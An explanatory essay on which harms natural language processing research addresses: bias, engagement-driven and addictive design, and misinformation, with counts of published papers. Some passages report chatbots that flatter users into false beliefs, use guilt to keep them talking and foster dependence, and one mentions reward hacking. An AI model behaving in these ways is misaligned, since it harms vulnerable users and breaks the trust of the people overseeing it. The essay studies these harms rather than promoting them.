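# Which harms natural language processing research studies, and which it should: bias, addictive design and misinformation

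## Natural language processing and how it came to study harm

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that builds systems to read, rank and write human language. Its researchers work in universities and technology companies and publish mostly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting is also called ACL. A public archive, the ACL Anthology, holds the papers. Until 2016, researchers wrote little about whether their systems could hurt anyone. The association now has an ethics committee, a place in its conferences for papers on ethics and bias, and a checklist on risks that every author must complete. Researchers still disagree about which harms they should study.

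### What NLP researchers build

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category. A spam filter, for example, sorts each email into the inbox or the junk folder. Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and some employers use them to assess job applications. The person whose post or application scores badly usually never sees the program.

A language model is a system trained to predict text. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word contains a small one. Developers turn large ones into chatbots by training them further to answer questions and hold a conversation. The public uses these chatbots directly, through a website or an app. The further training often involves a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's outputs. A company might show people two answers to the same question, record which they prefer, train the reward model to predict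 those preferences, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

A recommender system chooses and orders the posts, videos or articles a user sees, as on the home page of a video site. Some of its parts use NLP, such as the component that identifies a video's subject from its title and transcript. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by clicks, replies, time spent, length of conversation and return visits. Engineers can train a recommender system or a reward model to raise engagement or something else, using much the same technique for either goal.

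People use translation systems through an app or a button under a foreign-language post, but these systems also affect people who never chose them. *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology* (Bender, 2020) distinguishes people who choose a product, such as a voice assistant, from people who have no choice, such as a job applicant whose first interview is with a virtual agent. It also includes people who are not users at all, such as a man whom police arrested after a translation system mistranslated his words.

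### From three search results to a compulsory checklist

In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) attributed NLP researchers' lack of attention to ethics to the texts they studied. Research institutions require ethics approval for experiments on human subjects, but NLP researchers mostly worked on newspaper text and novels, which had little connection to any living writer's circumstances. Research on social media posts, by contrast, can affect the people who wrote them. Hovy and Spruit pointed to the public outcry over Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, in which researchers altered users' feeds to test the effect on their mood. They also searched the ACL Anthology for words beginning with "ethic" and found three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and one paper mostly about legal and quality issues in data sets.

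They then proposed a vocabulary. *Exclusion* comes from the data. Any collection of text reflects the people who wrote it, and a model trained on it treats all language as if they had written it, so it works less well for everyone else. Hovy and Spruit cited two studies from 2015 in which standard tools were significantly less accurate for young people and ethnic minorities. *Overgeneralisation* comes from the model, which gives an answer even when the evidence is weak. An email that addresses someone as the wrong gender does little damage, but the same method, trained on different labels, will guess sexual orientation or religion. Hovy and Spruit suggested that designers ask whether a false answer would be worse than no answer, and set a confidence level below which the system doesn't answer. Wrong guesses may also strengthen prejudices that people already hold, which is roughly what they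 meant by *bias confirmation*, a term they did not define separately.

*Topic overexposure* and *underexposure* concern the choice of research subjects. People tend to judge a thing important if examples of it come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Hovy and Spruit argued that if researchers kept reporting that one group's language was hard to process, others might come to see the group itself as difficult or abnormal. Underexposure is the opposite problem. In a sample of Twitter posts from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar. Hovy and Spruit blamed this partly on money, since English offers the biggest market, and partly on convenience, since existing English tools make the next English project easier. The same reasoning plausibly applies to harms, since one that already has data sets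 and a familiar name is easier to study than one that has neither.

*Dual use* means that a method built for one purpose also serves another. For example, statistical analysis of writing style can help establish where a historic text came from, but can also identify an anonymous political dissident.

Hovy and Spruit thought that researchers could treat exclusion and overgeneralisation with better algorithms, but that exposure problems needed careful research design and that dual use was hardly something an individual could solve. This may have influenced what the field did next, because a conventional NLP paper presents an algorithm with a measured improvement, not a judgement about priorities. Their scope may have mattered too. They set privacy aside as a problem for data science in general and concentrated on social justice, by which they meant equal opportunities to obtain resources, to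 be heard and to be represented. Addictive design fits badly into that scope, because a product can treat all its users alike and still keep them on it for too long.

The first ACL workshop on ethics in the field met in Valencia on 4 April 2017. Its proceedings, *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (Hovy, Spruit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2017), contain thirteen papers. Judging by the titles, five concerned gender, bias or fairness, among them Rachael Tatman's study of gender and dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions. Others dealt with clinical text, data protection and competitions in which research teams attempt the same task. No title mentions misinformation or the time people spend with a product.

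A second workshop followed in 2018. For the 2020 conference, the programme chairs created an "Ethics and NLP" track, a subject category with its own reviewers. They announced it in ACL's *The First Call for Papers is Out!*, noting that the subject had previously had a session and a workshop. The track received 44 of the conference's 3,429 submissions and accounted for 13 of its 779 accepted papers, less than 2 per cent in both cases (ACL, 2020). Authors could also submit work on harm to other tracks, such as the one for computational social science and social media, so these figures are a poor measure of the total.

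Ethics review began at about the same time. In March 2020, the ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing. The ethics chairs of NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, described how review worked there in 2021. The organisers gave authors extra space for an optional section on ethical considerations and asked ordinary reviewers to flag papers that raised concerns. Reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 submissions to the main track. The two chairs and a committee of 38 people from 22 countries then examined the flagged papers that needed a closer look, including those from the smaller industry and demonstration tracks. Of the 30 papers still in contention after the scientific reviews, the chairs recommended accepting 11 unchanged, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting 4.

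NAACL's program chairs had doubts about the ethics review. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they called it valuable but very difficult to do well, and objected that it came after the study was finished. They wanted to hand most of the job to institutional review boards, the university bodies that approve experiments on people. That would improve the timing but leave a gap. Bender (2024), who had been one of the two ethics chairs, pointed out in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process* that the people a language system affects often do not meet the definition of a human subject. For example, someone who loses a job offer because of a CV filter has not taken part in an experiment.

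The association kept its own ethics review. At its 2025 annual meeting, reviewers flagged 262 papers, ethics reviewers examined 154, and 10 were rejected on ethical grounds, according to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. At the European conference in 2026, the figures were 98, 49 and none.

Most authors meet the subject through a form. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that the association's conferences share, introduced the Responsible NLP Research Checklist in December 2021 and described it in *Arr Changes December* (2021) as "intended to inform and educate". Authors state whether they discussed the limitations and potential risks of their work, and where. The guidance gives disinformation, surveillance, unfairness, loss of privacy and environmental cost as examples of risk, and refers authors to Hovy and Spruit. Authors may answer "no" if they do so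 honestly and give a reason. Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has treated a badly completed checklist as possible grounds for desk rejection, which means rejection without a full review. A common fault is ticking "yes" to every question, including the irrelevant ones. Completed checklists have been published with accepted papers since the 2025 EMNLP conference, under a rule that ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

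These review procedures assess one paper at a time. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* limit the ethics chairs to problems in the execution of the research under review. Reviewers look for a risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field, so they are unlikely to flag a practice that everyone shares, and if nobody studies a harm, there is no paper on it to review. One checklist item does require authors to consider whether their research adds to the over- or underexposure of particular languages, topics or applications. But a topic becomes overexposed through many projects, and an author can answer only for one.

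### Harm, misconduct and error

Official documents in natural language processing use "ethics" for several things that should be kept separate. Research misconduct is dishonesty in doing or reporting research. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* give the example of researchers who copy a chart from an earlier paper and delete a competing method that beat their own. This deceives readers, though perhaps it harms nobody outside the field. Honest researchers can still build something dangerous, and the same guidelines describe a system that would expose people as gay or transgender and would be wrong about some of them. The ACL has a separate committee for plagiarism and similar offences, although its ethics reviewers may also raise concerns about dishonesty.

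A model can also be inaccurate without doing harm. One of the guidelines' examples of a bad ethics review condemns a model for reaching only 60 per cent accuracy in a country's schools. That figure may be the best anyone has achieved, and the model may still be useful. Errors do harm when people rely on the output and have no good way to check or contest it.

A system can also do harm when it works correctly, so the NAACL reviewers considered separately what happens when the technology works, when it gives wrong results and when someone misuses it. Bender's two case studies show why that separation is useful. For the 2020 round of GermEval, a German-language competition, the organisers invited teams to predict, from college applicants' writing alone, how the applicants would rank based on their school grades and IQ scores. Critics doubted that the writing contained enough information for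 this and worried about what people would do with such a tool if it succeeded. The organisers changed the title and added a panel discussion, but kept the task.

The other case was a 2019 system that predicted prison terms, in months, from the accusations and charges in Chinese court records. Leins, Lau and Baldwin replied in 2020 that decisions about human freedom arguably should not involve an algorithm at all, and greater accuracy would not resolve that objection. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras answered a year later that academic freedom also matters, and warned of a "threat of moralism" if ethical values other than the disinterested pursuit of knowledge become integral goals of research. Anyone who fully accepts that warning will doubt that a research field should rank harms at all. Bender held that journals and conferences already judge academic quality, and that ethical practice and scientific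 validity almost never conflict.

### Harms that NLP causes and harms it is meant to reduce

Natural language processing researchers work on two different kinds of harm. Some study damage that language systems do, such as a mistranslation that led to an arrest, or a CV filter that learned to favour typically masculine hobbies. Much of this work concerns bias, which researchers divide into allocational harm (unfairly withholding things like jobs) and representational harm (demeaning a group or leaving it out). Other researchers build tools against damage that people do to each other, such as classifiers that detect hate speech.

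Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020) observed in *Case Study* that nobody can read the millions of comments that arrive on social media, so software has to pick out the ones a human should look at. They also showed how such software fails, using a sentiment tool that gave a positive label to a comment calling someone's prose too concise for a girl's. They argued that if platforms everywhere relied on surface wording in this way, abusive users would rephrase their comments.

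Toxicity filters can themselves cause harm. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Only Way is Ethics* that these filters tend to flag sentences merely for mentioning a marginalised group. Developers who use them to clean training data may therefore remove text by or about the people they hoped to protect.

Research on harms caused by NLP systems needs different evidence of success from research on detecting harmful content. If a company's own system causes the harm, the company can change or withdraw the system, and researchers can test whether the harm then falls. A detector helps only if somebody deploys it and people encounter less abuse or falsehood as a result, which a test-set score does not establish. Researchers can therefore publish many papers on hate speech while barely examining the products that NLP helps to build. Misinformation falls into both categories, because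 people spread false claims that researchers try to detect, and language models also generate them. When a feed or chatbot keeps people using it against their own wishes, the harm comes mainly from the system itself.

By 2020, according to Prabhumoye and colleagues, "ethics" within NLP had come to refer primarily to bias, and they left bias out of their own case studies because it had already received so much attention. Kenneth Church, a senior figure in the field, and his colleagues have argued that this focus has drawn attention away from addictive and dangerous products that companies build for profit. To judge whether the field has chosen the right harms, one would have to know how much damage each harm does and how much of it further research could prevent, as well as how many papers address it. The number of papers alone is not enough, because a small or intractable problem may deserve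 only a small literature.

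## The argument that the field has concentrated on the wrong harms

In *Emerging trends: Unfair, biased, addictive, dangerous, deadly, and insanely profitable*, Church, Schoene and colleagues (2022) sorted the harms that critics blame on computing into two groups. They called bias and unfairness Risks 1.0, as in algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or who gets out of jail. Risks 2.0 are the dangers of products that companies tune to raise engagement, including addiction, misinformation, polarised politics, opposition to vaccines, riots and genocide. Church and colleagues wanted more research on both, especially Risks 2.0.

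They presented the article as a survey of criticisms from other fields. They wrote that they were not experts in those fields, promised not to advocate views of their own, and asked only that computer scientists work on a response. They did not quite keep the promise, because in their own voice they compared social media to Frankenstein's monster and blamed the companies rather than the people who write or believe falsehoods. Many of their most serious examples come from *The Chaos Machine* (2022), a book by the journalist Max Fisher.

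### The argument in four premises

Church and colleagues did not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. NLP research on harm is mostly about bias and fairness.
2. Products built to maximise engagement do at least as much harm as biased systems.
3. Machine learning helped to cause that harm.
4. Classifiers and moderation will not fix it while companies profit from it.

They concluded that researchers should do more about addictive and dangerous products without doing less about bias. If the number of researchers is fixed, the field would have to drop other work to do this, and they did not say which work.

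The section on neglect covers whether NLP researchers mostly study bias, as the argument claims, and the section on bias covers what that research has achieved. The sections on feeds, chatbots and misinformation cover whether the claims about the size of the harm and machine learning's part in it are correct. The section on commercial incentives covers whether the argument is right that classifiers and moderation will fail.

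Church and colleagues supported their claim that bias dominates by listing work by NLP researchers on bias, hate speech, abusive language and fake news detection, rather than by counting papers. The work on fake news counts against them, since it is research on misinformation. They also cited a 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues, who read 146 papers on bias in NLP and found that most ignored relevant work in other disciplines. Church and colleagues added that the ten most-cited papers that refer to the survey were all computer science, whereas eight of the ten most-cited works in its bibliography came from fields such as sociology and psychology. This comparison is weak, because the most-cited paper in the first group introduced the language model GPT-3 and is not mainly about bias. Evidence that bias research is insular also doesn't show that there is too much of it.

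They also did not compare the damage done by engagement with the damage done by bias. The closest they came was to argue that correlated risks are worse than independent ones because the losses arrive together. They said social media helps small groups find one another, so false beliefs cluster. Their example, from Fisher, was California in 2014, where only 30 per cent of pupils at some schools were vaccinated, although 85 per cent of people polled supported a stricter vaccine law. But harms from bias can be correlated too. If many employers buy the same CV filter, the same applicants lose out at all of them.

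Church and colleagues begin their account of how machine learning does damage with recommender systems. Engineers train a system to predict which posts a person will click, like or answer, and it puts those posts first. If people respond more to outrage, the system will show them more of it, even if nobody intends any harm. Church and colleagues add two findings from psychology. People keep repeating an action when its rewards are unpredictable, as with a slot machine, and likes arrive in much the same way. People also tend to believe a false claim more after repeated exposure (the illusory truth effect), so a feed that repeats a popular falsehood makes it more convincing.

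As evidence of causation, they cited Fisher's report that mob violence in Sri Lanka stopped when the government blocked social media, and a 2021 study by Müller and Schwarz in which the link between anti-refugee posts and hate crime disappeared during Facebook and internet outages. Both cases concern access to whole platforms, so neither isolates the effect of machine learning. Sri Lanka's block also covered WhatsApp, which does not rank messages for engagement.

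The argument that classifiers and moderation will fail is economic. Moderators cost Facebook and YouTube money, while the teams that raise engagement bring it in, so Church and colleagues expected the engagement teams to win out. While Facebook was reporting progress in hiring, Fisher's colleague Amanda Taub found an outsourcing firm whose 25 openings for Sinhalese-speaking Facebook moderators had gone unfilled for nine months. A company that gives up engagement may also lose out to competitors that do not. Church and colleagues argued that even a perfect toxicity classifier would be no use, since a company could use it to promote toxic posts instead.

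Some of their examples are less bleak. Reddit banned about 15,000 of its most toxic users in 2015 and, by Fisher's account, hate speech among the rest fell by 80 per cent. Church and colleagues treated this as an exception that larger platforms declined to copy. They also named face recognition as one of the more successful cases of outside pressure. Legislatures and companies limited its use after Buolamwini and Gebru reported in 2018 that commercial systems were less accurate for some groups than for others. Their study was research on bias, and it suggests that researchers can sometimes get a company to change by measuring a fault and publishing the result.

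If classifiers cannot help, it is unclear what more NLP research would involve. Most of the article's suggestions are for regulators, employees, advertisers and the press. The technical ones are small. Students could track how the public feels about a brand from the words people associate with it, and platforms could monitor who views innocent videos of children, to notice when paedophiles start to gather. Someone who accepted the whole argument might reasonably decide that lawyers and economists should do the work.

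### Facebook and the charge of "pivoting"

Church and colleagues reported that journalists accuse technologists of "pivoting", or talking about their progress on bias when asked about addictive and dangerous products. The accusation comes from Hao's (2021) MIT Technology Review article, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, in which she described her interviews with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Facebook's Responsible AI team. Quiñonero had earlier led work on the machine learning that chose ads and posts for Facebook's users. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, the company asked him to examine how its algorithms were affecting society.

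Facebook's communications director for AI had invited Hao to look at the company's work. She wanted to know what Quiñonero's team was doing about lies and hate speech. By her account, the two men dropped or redirected the subject each time she raised it and would discuss only bias, such as a system that shows housing ads to white people but not to minorities.

Hao wrote that bias became the team's top priority in September 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called Quiñonero to a meeting about it. Donald Trump and other Republicans had been accusing the company of suppressing conservatives. Hao argued that work on bias suited Facebook because it might head off regulation, whereas work on misinformation would reduce engagement and so threaten growth. A Facebook spokesperson denied this and told her that the company built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

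A former researcher told Hao that members of Facebook's policy team had blocked a medical misinformation detector because it affected conservatives more than liberals. The detector had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Under the Responsible AI team's guidance, however, a fair model flags more of one side's posts if that side posts more misinformation. If the researcher's account is right, the policy team used an idea of fairness as a reason not to act on misinformation, so work on bias and work on misinformation can conflict even when there are enough people to do both. A spokesperson for the policy team denied any pattern of such behaviour and would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

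Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, called the article's core narrative incorrect but did not dispute its facts, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, complained of factual errors. VentureBeat reported that Hao and her editor had reviewed the complaints and found no errors.

LeCun also made substantive arguments on Twitter, which appear in The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021). He wrote that polarisation had fallen in many countries where people use Facebook just as much as Americans do, and he blamed cable news and talk radio for the American trend. Facebook had admitted doing too little to stop people from using it to incite violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. LeCun wrote that the company had built a Burmese–English translation system so that English-speaking moderators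 could help, while also building detectors for hateful and violent speech in Burmese, but he conceded that this had not come quickly enough. His thread had begun by announcing new Facebook research on fairness. Hao said that the company had given her the paper early and timed its publication to coincide with her article.

Two weeks later, Representative Debbie Dingell cited the article when she questioned Mark Zuckerberg in Congress, according to MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem* (2021). She asked whether his earlier claim that posts get more engagement the more likely they are to break Facebook's rules was still accurate. Zuckerberg had published a chart of that relationship in 2018, along with a plan to reduce the distribution of borderline posts. BuzzFeed News reported on an internal Facebook playbook for answering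 criticism about polarisation. The playbook left out a departing employee's warning that Facebook's recommendations could quickly lead users to conspiracy theories.

Hao's evidence concerns one company, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. Church and colleagues discussed it under the heading "Reporters are accusing our field of pivoting", which goes further than Hao, who described a manager and a communications director at a company under attack. Church and colleagues also wrote of a "growing concern" that the criticism could apply to NLP, but did not say whose concern it was. A university researcher who studies bias has no company product to defend, and may have chosen the subject because the data sets exist or because the victims are easy to identify. However, many NLP researchers work for such companies, so the field is far from fully separate from them.

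### Three groups and what divides them

Church and Chandrasekar (2023), in *Emerging trends*, added a third group, Risks 3.0, for spyware and cyber weapons. They had noticed NLP researchers' interest in deepfakes and wondered whether the problem was the technology or its users' malicious intent, so they looked at technology designed to cause harm. Their main example was Pegasus, spyware sold by the Israeli company NSO Group. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything, copy messages and switch on the microphone. Journalists investigated it after a leak of 50,000 targeted phone numbers, many belonging to other journalists.

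Church and Chandrasekar judged spyware less profitable than social media but more destructive. Spyware involves little language processing, and their technical suggestions, such as keeping login codes on a separate device and storing records of network traffic, belong to computer security.

They did not state a principle that divides the three groups. The kind of harm does not fully explain the division, although unfairness, addiction and spying are plainly different. Risks 2.0 includes suicide, riots and low vaccination rates, which have little in common except their supposed cause. It also includes genocide, which could be grouped with unfairness because it is about the most extreme result that prejudice can have.

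Intent distinguishes spyware from the other harms, but not biased algorithms from addictive feeds, because Church and colleagues accepted that the designers of either may have meant no harm. They also quoted Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who recalled that he and Zuckerberg had understood from the beginning that they were exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology, and "did it anyway".

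The argument depends most on its claim that technical remedies will fail against Risks 2.0 because those harms are profitable. If profit separates these risks from bias, bias should be cheap for a company to fix and addictive design expensive. That is often plausible. A speech recogniser that understands more accents has more customers, while a feed that people close sooner shows fewer ads. But Hao reported that the US housing department had accused Facebook of inferring attributes such as users' race and using them to decide who saw housing ads. Advertisers pay Facebook for precise targeting, so fixing that bias might cost the company money.

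Church and colleagues were also inconsistent about where research on toxic language belongs. They use Risks 1.0 to mean bias and fairness for most of the article, but write "Risks 1.0 (toxicity classifiers)" in the conclusion. Church (2023), in *Emerging trends*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, likewise equated Risks 1.0 with toxicity detection. Yet hate speech was one of the subjects Hao accused Facebook's team of avoiding. The field looks much more preoccupied with bias if papers on detecting hate speech count as Risks 1.0 than if they count as Risks 2.0.

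### Hard cases

A platform's toxicity filter might delete harmless posts in a minority dialect because the people who labelled its training data mistook ordinary dialect words for insults. This would be bias, a Risks 1.0 harm that nobody intended and that doesn't benefit the platform. But the platform would have installed the filter because the public wanted protection from dangerous content, a Risks 2.0 concern. Work on Risks 2.0 can therefore make Risks 1.0 worse, so anyone testing such a filter would have to measure how much harmless speech it removes as well as how much abuse.

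Suppose a feed promotes posts containing slurs because slurs draw angry replies, and its ranking system counts every reply as engagement. A researcher on bias would call this representational harm, since the posts demean a group. Church and colleagues would presumably call it Risks 2.0, since the ranking target gives the posts their audience. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different experiments. One researcher might build a better slur detector and demote the posts it flags, while another might stop rewarding angry replies and see whether slurs reach fewer people. The second experiment could also help with insults that no detector recognises, so classifying the harm by its cause seems more useful here.

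A chatbot that flatters a lonely user into a false belief is harder to classify. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes escapist role play, "pseudosocial" companions that act as if they had an emotional stake in the relationship, and "epistemic rabbit holes". This user's case could fit both of the last two. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists real cases that include delusional thinking and a death after risky travel by someone who falsely believed they were in a relationship with an AI.

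The harm resembles Risks 2.0, but profit may have little to do with it. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their preferences will favour flattery, even if nobody at the company wants longer conversations. Where users pay a flat monthly fee, long conversations use more computing time without adding revenue. Only one user sees the falsehood, so a moderator who looks for claims that spread would miss it. Church and colleagues submitted their article two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they assumed that harm comes through a feed of other people's posts.

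### Where other taxonomies put addictive design

In 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published a widely used taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. It has six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human–computer interaction harms
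- automation, access and environmental harms

Bias and toxic language share the first area, much as they share Risks 1.0 in Church and colleagues' looser usage. Misinformation has its own area. Addictive design is not a named risk, but it fits best under human–computer interaction, which covers people's overreliance on a conversational system because it seems human, and the exploitation of their trust. The scheme covers only language models, so it excludes social media feeds.

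More recent taxonomies do include addiction. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media commentary about AI, lists addiction, dependency and over-reliance as a subcategory of psychological distress and emotional harm. The definition mentions compulsive design, emotional validation, withdrawal symptoms and social isolation, and leaves out ordinary frustration with software. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for detecting manipulation by chatbots, uses two categories. Using guilt to keep someone on a platform counts as emotional harm, while presenting an AI as human-like so that the user comes to depend on it counts as psychological harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), on AI companions, separates damage to a particular relationship from a wider withdrawal from other people.

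These taxonomies sort harms mainly by what happens to the people affected, whereas Risks 2.0 groups them by the business that produces them. Church and colleagues would therefore treat a chatbot that keeps people talking by telling them false stories as one problem, while Weidinger and colleagues would treat it as two, because they separate misinformation from harms of interaction. Anyone who counts papers has to choose a scheme first, so two careful people could get different totals from the same archive.

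## Neglect: what counts of published papers show

Church and colleagues claimed that bias dominates NLP research on harm, but they did not count papers to support this. Several other groups have counted papers, some before the claim was made and some after, so part of it can be checked against their results.

A harm can be neglected in three senses. There may be few papers about it. There may be many papers, but too few for the damage it does. A thousand papers would be plenty for a nuisance but very few for a cause of mass violence. Or NLP researchers may publish little on it because other fields, such as human–computer interaction, public health or economics, already study it. A count of NLP papers shows only the first kind of neglect.

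### Four counts of the ACL Anthology

The four main counts all concern "social good", which is broader than harm. For example, research on a program that helps children learn arithmetic falls under social good but does not study a harm.

Fortuna, Pérez-Mayos and colleagues (2021), in *Cartography of Natural Language Processing for Social Good*, searched 52,288 papers for keywords such as "cancer", "tutor", "fake news" and "racism". They dropped misleading keywords such as "genetic", which mostly found papers on genetic algorithms, a programming technique. They found that 9.63 per cent of the papers were explicitly about social good. The share stayed around 5 per cent a year until 2010 and passed 20 per cent in 2020. Healthcare was the largest area, followed by social care, which included racism and the gender gap, and then "media corrupted communication", which combined fake news with toxic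 language. Fortuna and colleagues called their total a lower bound because the search missed relevant papers that used none of the keywords.

*How Good Is NLP?* (Jin, Chauhan and colleagues, 2021) reports a much smaller count, based on human judgement. One experienced researcher labelled all 570 long papers from the 2020 ACL conference and found 89 with a clear social benefit, just under 16 per cent. The conference's ethics track had accepted only 13 papers, so most of this work appeared in other tracks. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Misinformation came second, ahead of bias mitigation.

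This result is evidence against the premise that research on harm is mostly about bias, and it dates from shortly before Church and colleagues wrote their article. But it covers only one conference and depends on one person's labels. Jin and colleagues also had a separate category for equality, and misinformation might no longer be ahead if those papers were counted with the ones on bias mitigation.

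For *Beyond Good Intentions* (Gonzalez, Jin and colleagues, 2023), two researchers labelled a random sample of 5,000 papers and judged 592 of them, or 11.84 per cent, to be about social good. The group trained a classifier on part of the sample and ran it on all 76,229 papers that the Anthology held in May 2022. The classifier classed 13.07 per cent of the archive as social good, and 19.0 per cent of the papers from 2020. In tests, it found about 74 per cent of the social-good papers, and about 78 per cent of its picks were correct. The missed papers and wrong picks roughly cancel out in the total.

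They then sorted the papers by the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. Of the 592 papers in the hand-labelled sample, 202 concerned health, 189 peace and 96 education. Only 18 came under gender equality and 31 under reducing inequalities. This suggests that bias is a small subject, though the sample covers the whole archive, including decades when hardly anyone in the field wrote about it.

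The most recent count is very different. For *NLP for Social Good*, Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, read the titles and abstracts of 47,078 papers and assign each to any of nine domains that seemed relevant. They give the period as 2019–2024 in one place and 2019–2025 in another. The model assigned at least one domain to 36,030 papers (76.5 per cent).

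Ranasinghe (2026), in *Natural language processing for social good*, a journal column, gave approximate numbers of papers by topic. Inclusion and inequalities had over 19,000 papers, AI harms over 15,000 and education 13,700. Healthcare had 5,400, digital violence (mainly hate speech and harassment) 4,800 and misinformation 4,200. Peacebuilding and poverty had about 1,000 each, and environmental protection had 380.

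### Why the results differ eightfold

The highest estimate is about eight times the lowest, partly because the counts cover different years. Fortuna and colleagues searched an archive going back decades, whereas Karamolegkou and colleagues began with 2019. For 2020 alone, both the keyword search and the classifier of Gonzalez and colleagues gave about 20 per cent. The choice of years therefore explains a rise from 10 per cent to perhaps 20, but not to 76.5.

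The categories also differ. In their instructions to the model, Karamolegkou and colleagues defined work on AI harms as "improving transparency, accountability, and fairness" to prevent unintended harm. That definition covers much technical research on how models work, which has become more common since 2019. But Jin and colleagues also counted interpretability as social good, and their figure was only 16 per cent.

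Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how readily the model assigned labels. A keyword search misses any paper without the right word, whereas a language model told to choose every relevant domain can find some relevance in almost anything, especially when the domains are broad aims. A system that answers questions might help a pupil, so the model could label it as education. It gave that label to 29 per cent of all papers, while the human labellers in the earlier study gave it to less than 2 per cent of their sample. Chatbots have increased interest in teaching tools, but hardly enough to explain that gap. Karamolegkou and colleagues reported no error rate for the domain labels, so nobody can correct the totals.

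Multiple labels inflate the domain totals. Labelled papers had 1.82 domains on average, so the nine totals add up to about 65,000. A paper on gender bias in chatbots, for example, could easily count under both inclusion and AI harms, since both definitions mention fairness. Multiple labels don't affect the 76.5 per cent, because that figure counts each paper once however many domains it has.

Adding those two domains together to get 34,000 papers on bias would therefore be a mistake, because it would count many papers twice and include many others that have little to do with bias. Karamolegkou and colleagues' inclusion domain includes work on sign-language translation and reading aids, and their AI harms domain includes work on leaks of private data, invented facts and the energy that models consume.

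### Where a paper on addictive design would go

None of the four groups had a category for addictive design. The table shows where papers on bias, misinformation and addictive design would probably have ended up.

| Count | Bias | Misinformation | Addictive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and colleagues | Ethics or social care | Same category as toxic language | No category |
| Jin and colleagues | Bias mitigation or equality | Its own category | "Others" |
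| Gonzalez and colleagues | UN goals on gender and inequality | No goal of its own | No goal of its own |
| Karamolegkou and colleagues | Inclusion, AI harms or both | Its own domain | AI harms or healthcare, if anywhere |

These counts cannot show whether NLP researchers neglect addictive design. Even if they had published 500 papers on it since 2019, those papers could have gone unnoticed among the 15,000 on AI harms.

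The missing category is still weak evidence of low interest, because these researchers were trying to list the social problems that matter to their field. The survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues, which has 33 authors, follows the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues in its discussion of AI harms, but has no heading for human–computer interaction harms, where addictive design would belong. Karamolegkou and colleagues mention overreliance and manipulation as subjects that "additional studies could examine", and they warn that people who use language models for mental health support may become too dependent on them. Ranasinghe's list of neglected subjects consists of poverty, peacebuilding and environmental protection.

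Counting papers on addictive design directly would be cheap. Labelling all 47,078 papers by domain cost Karamolegkou and colleagues about $12, so someone could add a definition of addictive design, run the model again and check a sample by hand. Keywords alone would work badly because they would also match papers on other subjects. One of the survey's examples of research on detecting addiction uses Reddit posts about opioids, and a search for "engagement" would presumably find many papers about pupils paying attention in class.

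### A search that included the word "addictive"

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for research on addictive design, though not in the ACL Anthology. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly language models, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for keywords connected with particular risks.

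They divided credit for each paper among institutions by share of authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

The search for misinformation, which also covered spam and phishing, found 53 university papers and 8 company papers, or a little over 1 per cent of the total. A "behavioural" category had 16 university papers and 6 company papers. Its keywords covered flattery by chatbots, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a system is scored). Strauss and colleagues reported that none of these papers dealt with addiction or the risks of forming a relationship with an AI.

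That is the best available evidence that papers on addictive design are scarce, but the search was narrow. "Addictive" was the only keyword that referred directly to the subject. The search would have missed a paper about emotional dependence, companionship or time spent with a chatbot unless it used one of the keywords. The figure of zero is also old, because the search ended in March 2025, before *The AI Genie Phenomenon* and *From Reliance to Overreliance* came out.

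A few papers can also attract many citations. The companies' 6 behavioural papers had 581, while the universities' 16 had 198. Some of the companies' influence may come from Anthropic's research on flattery and reward hacking, which Strauss and colleagues named as an exception to the general pattern.

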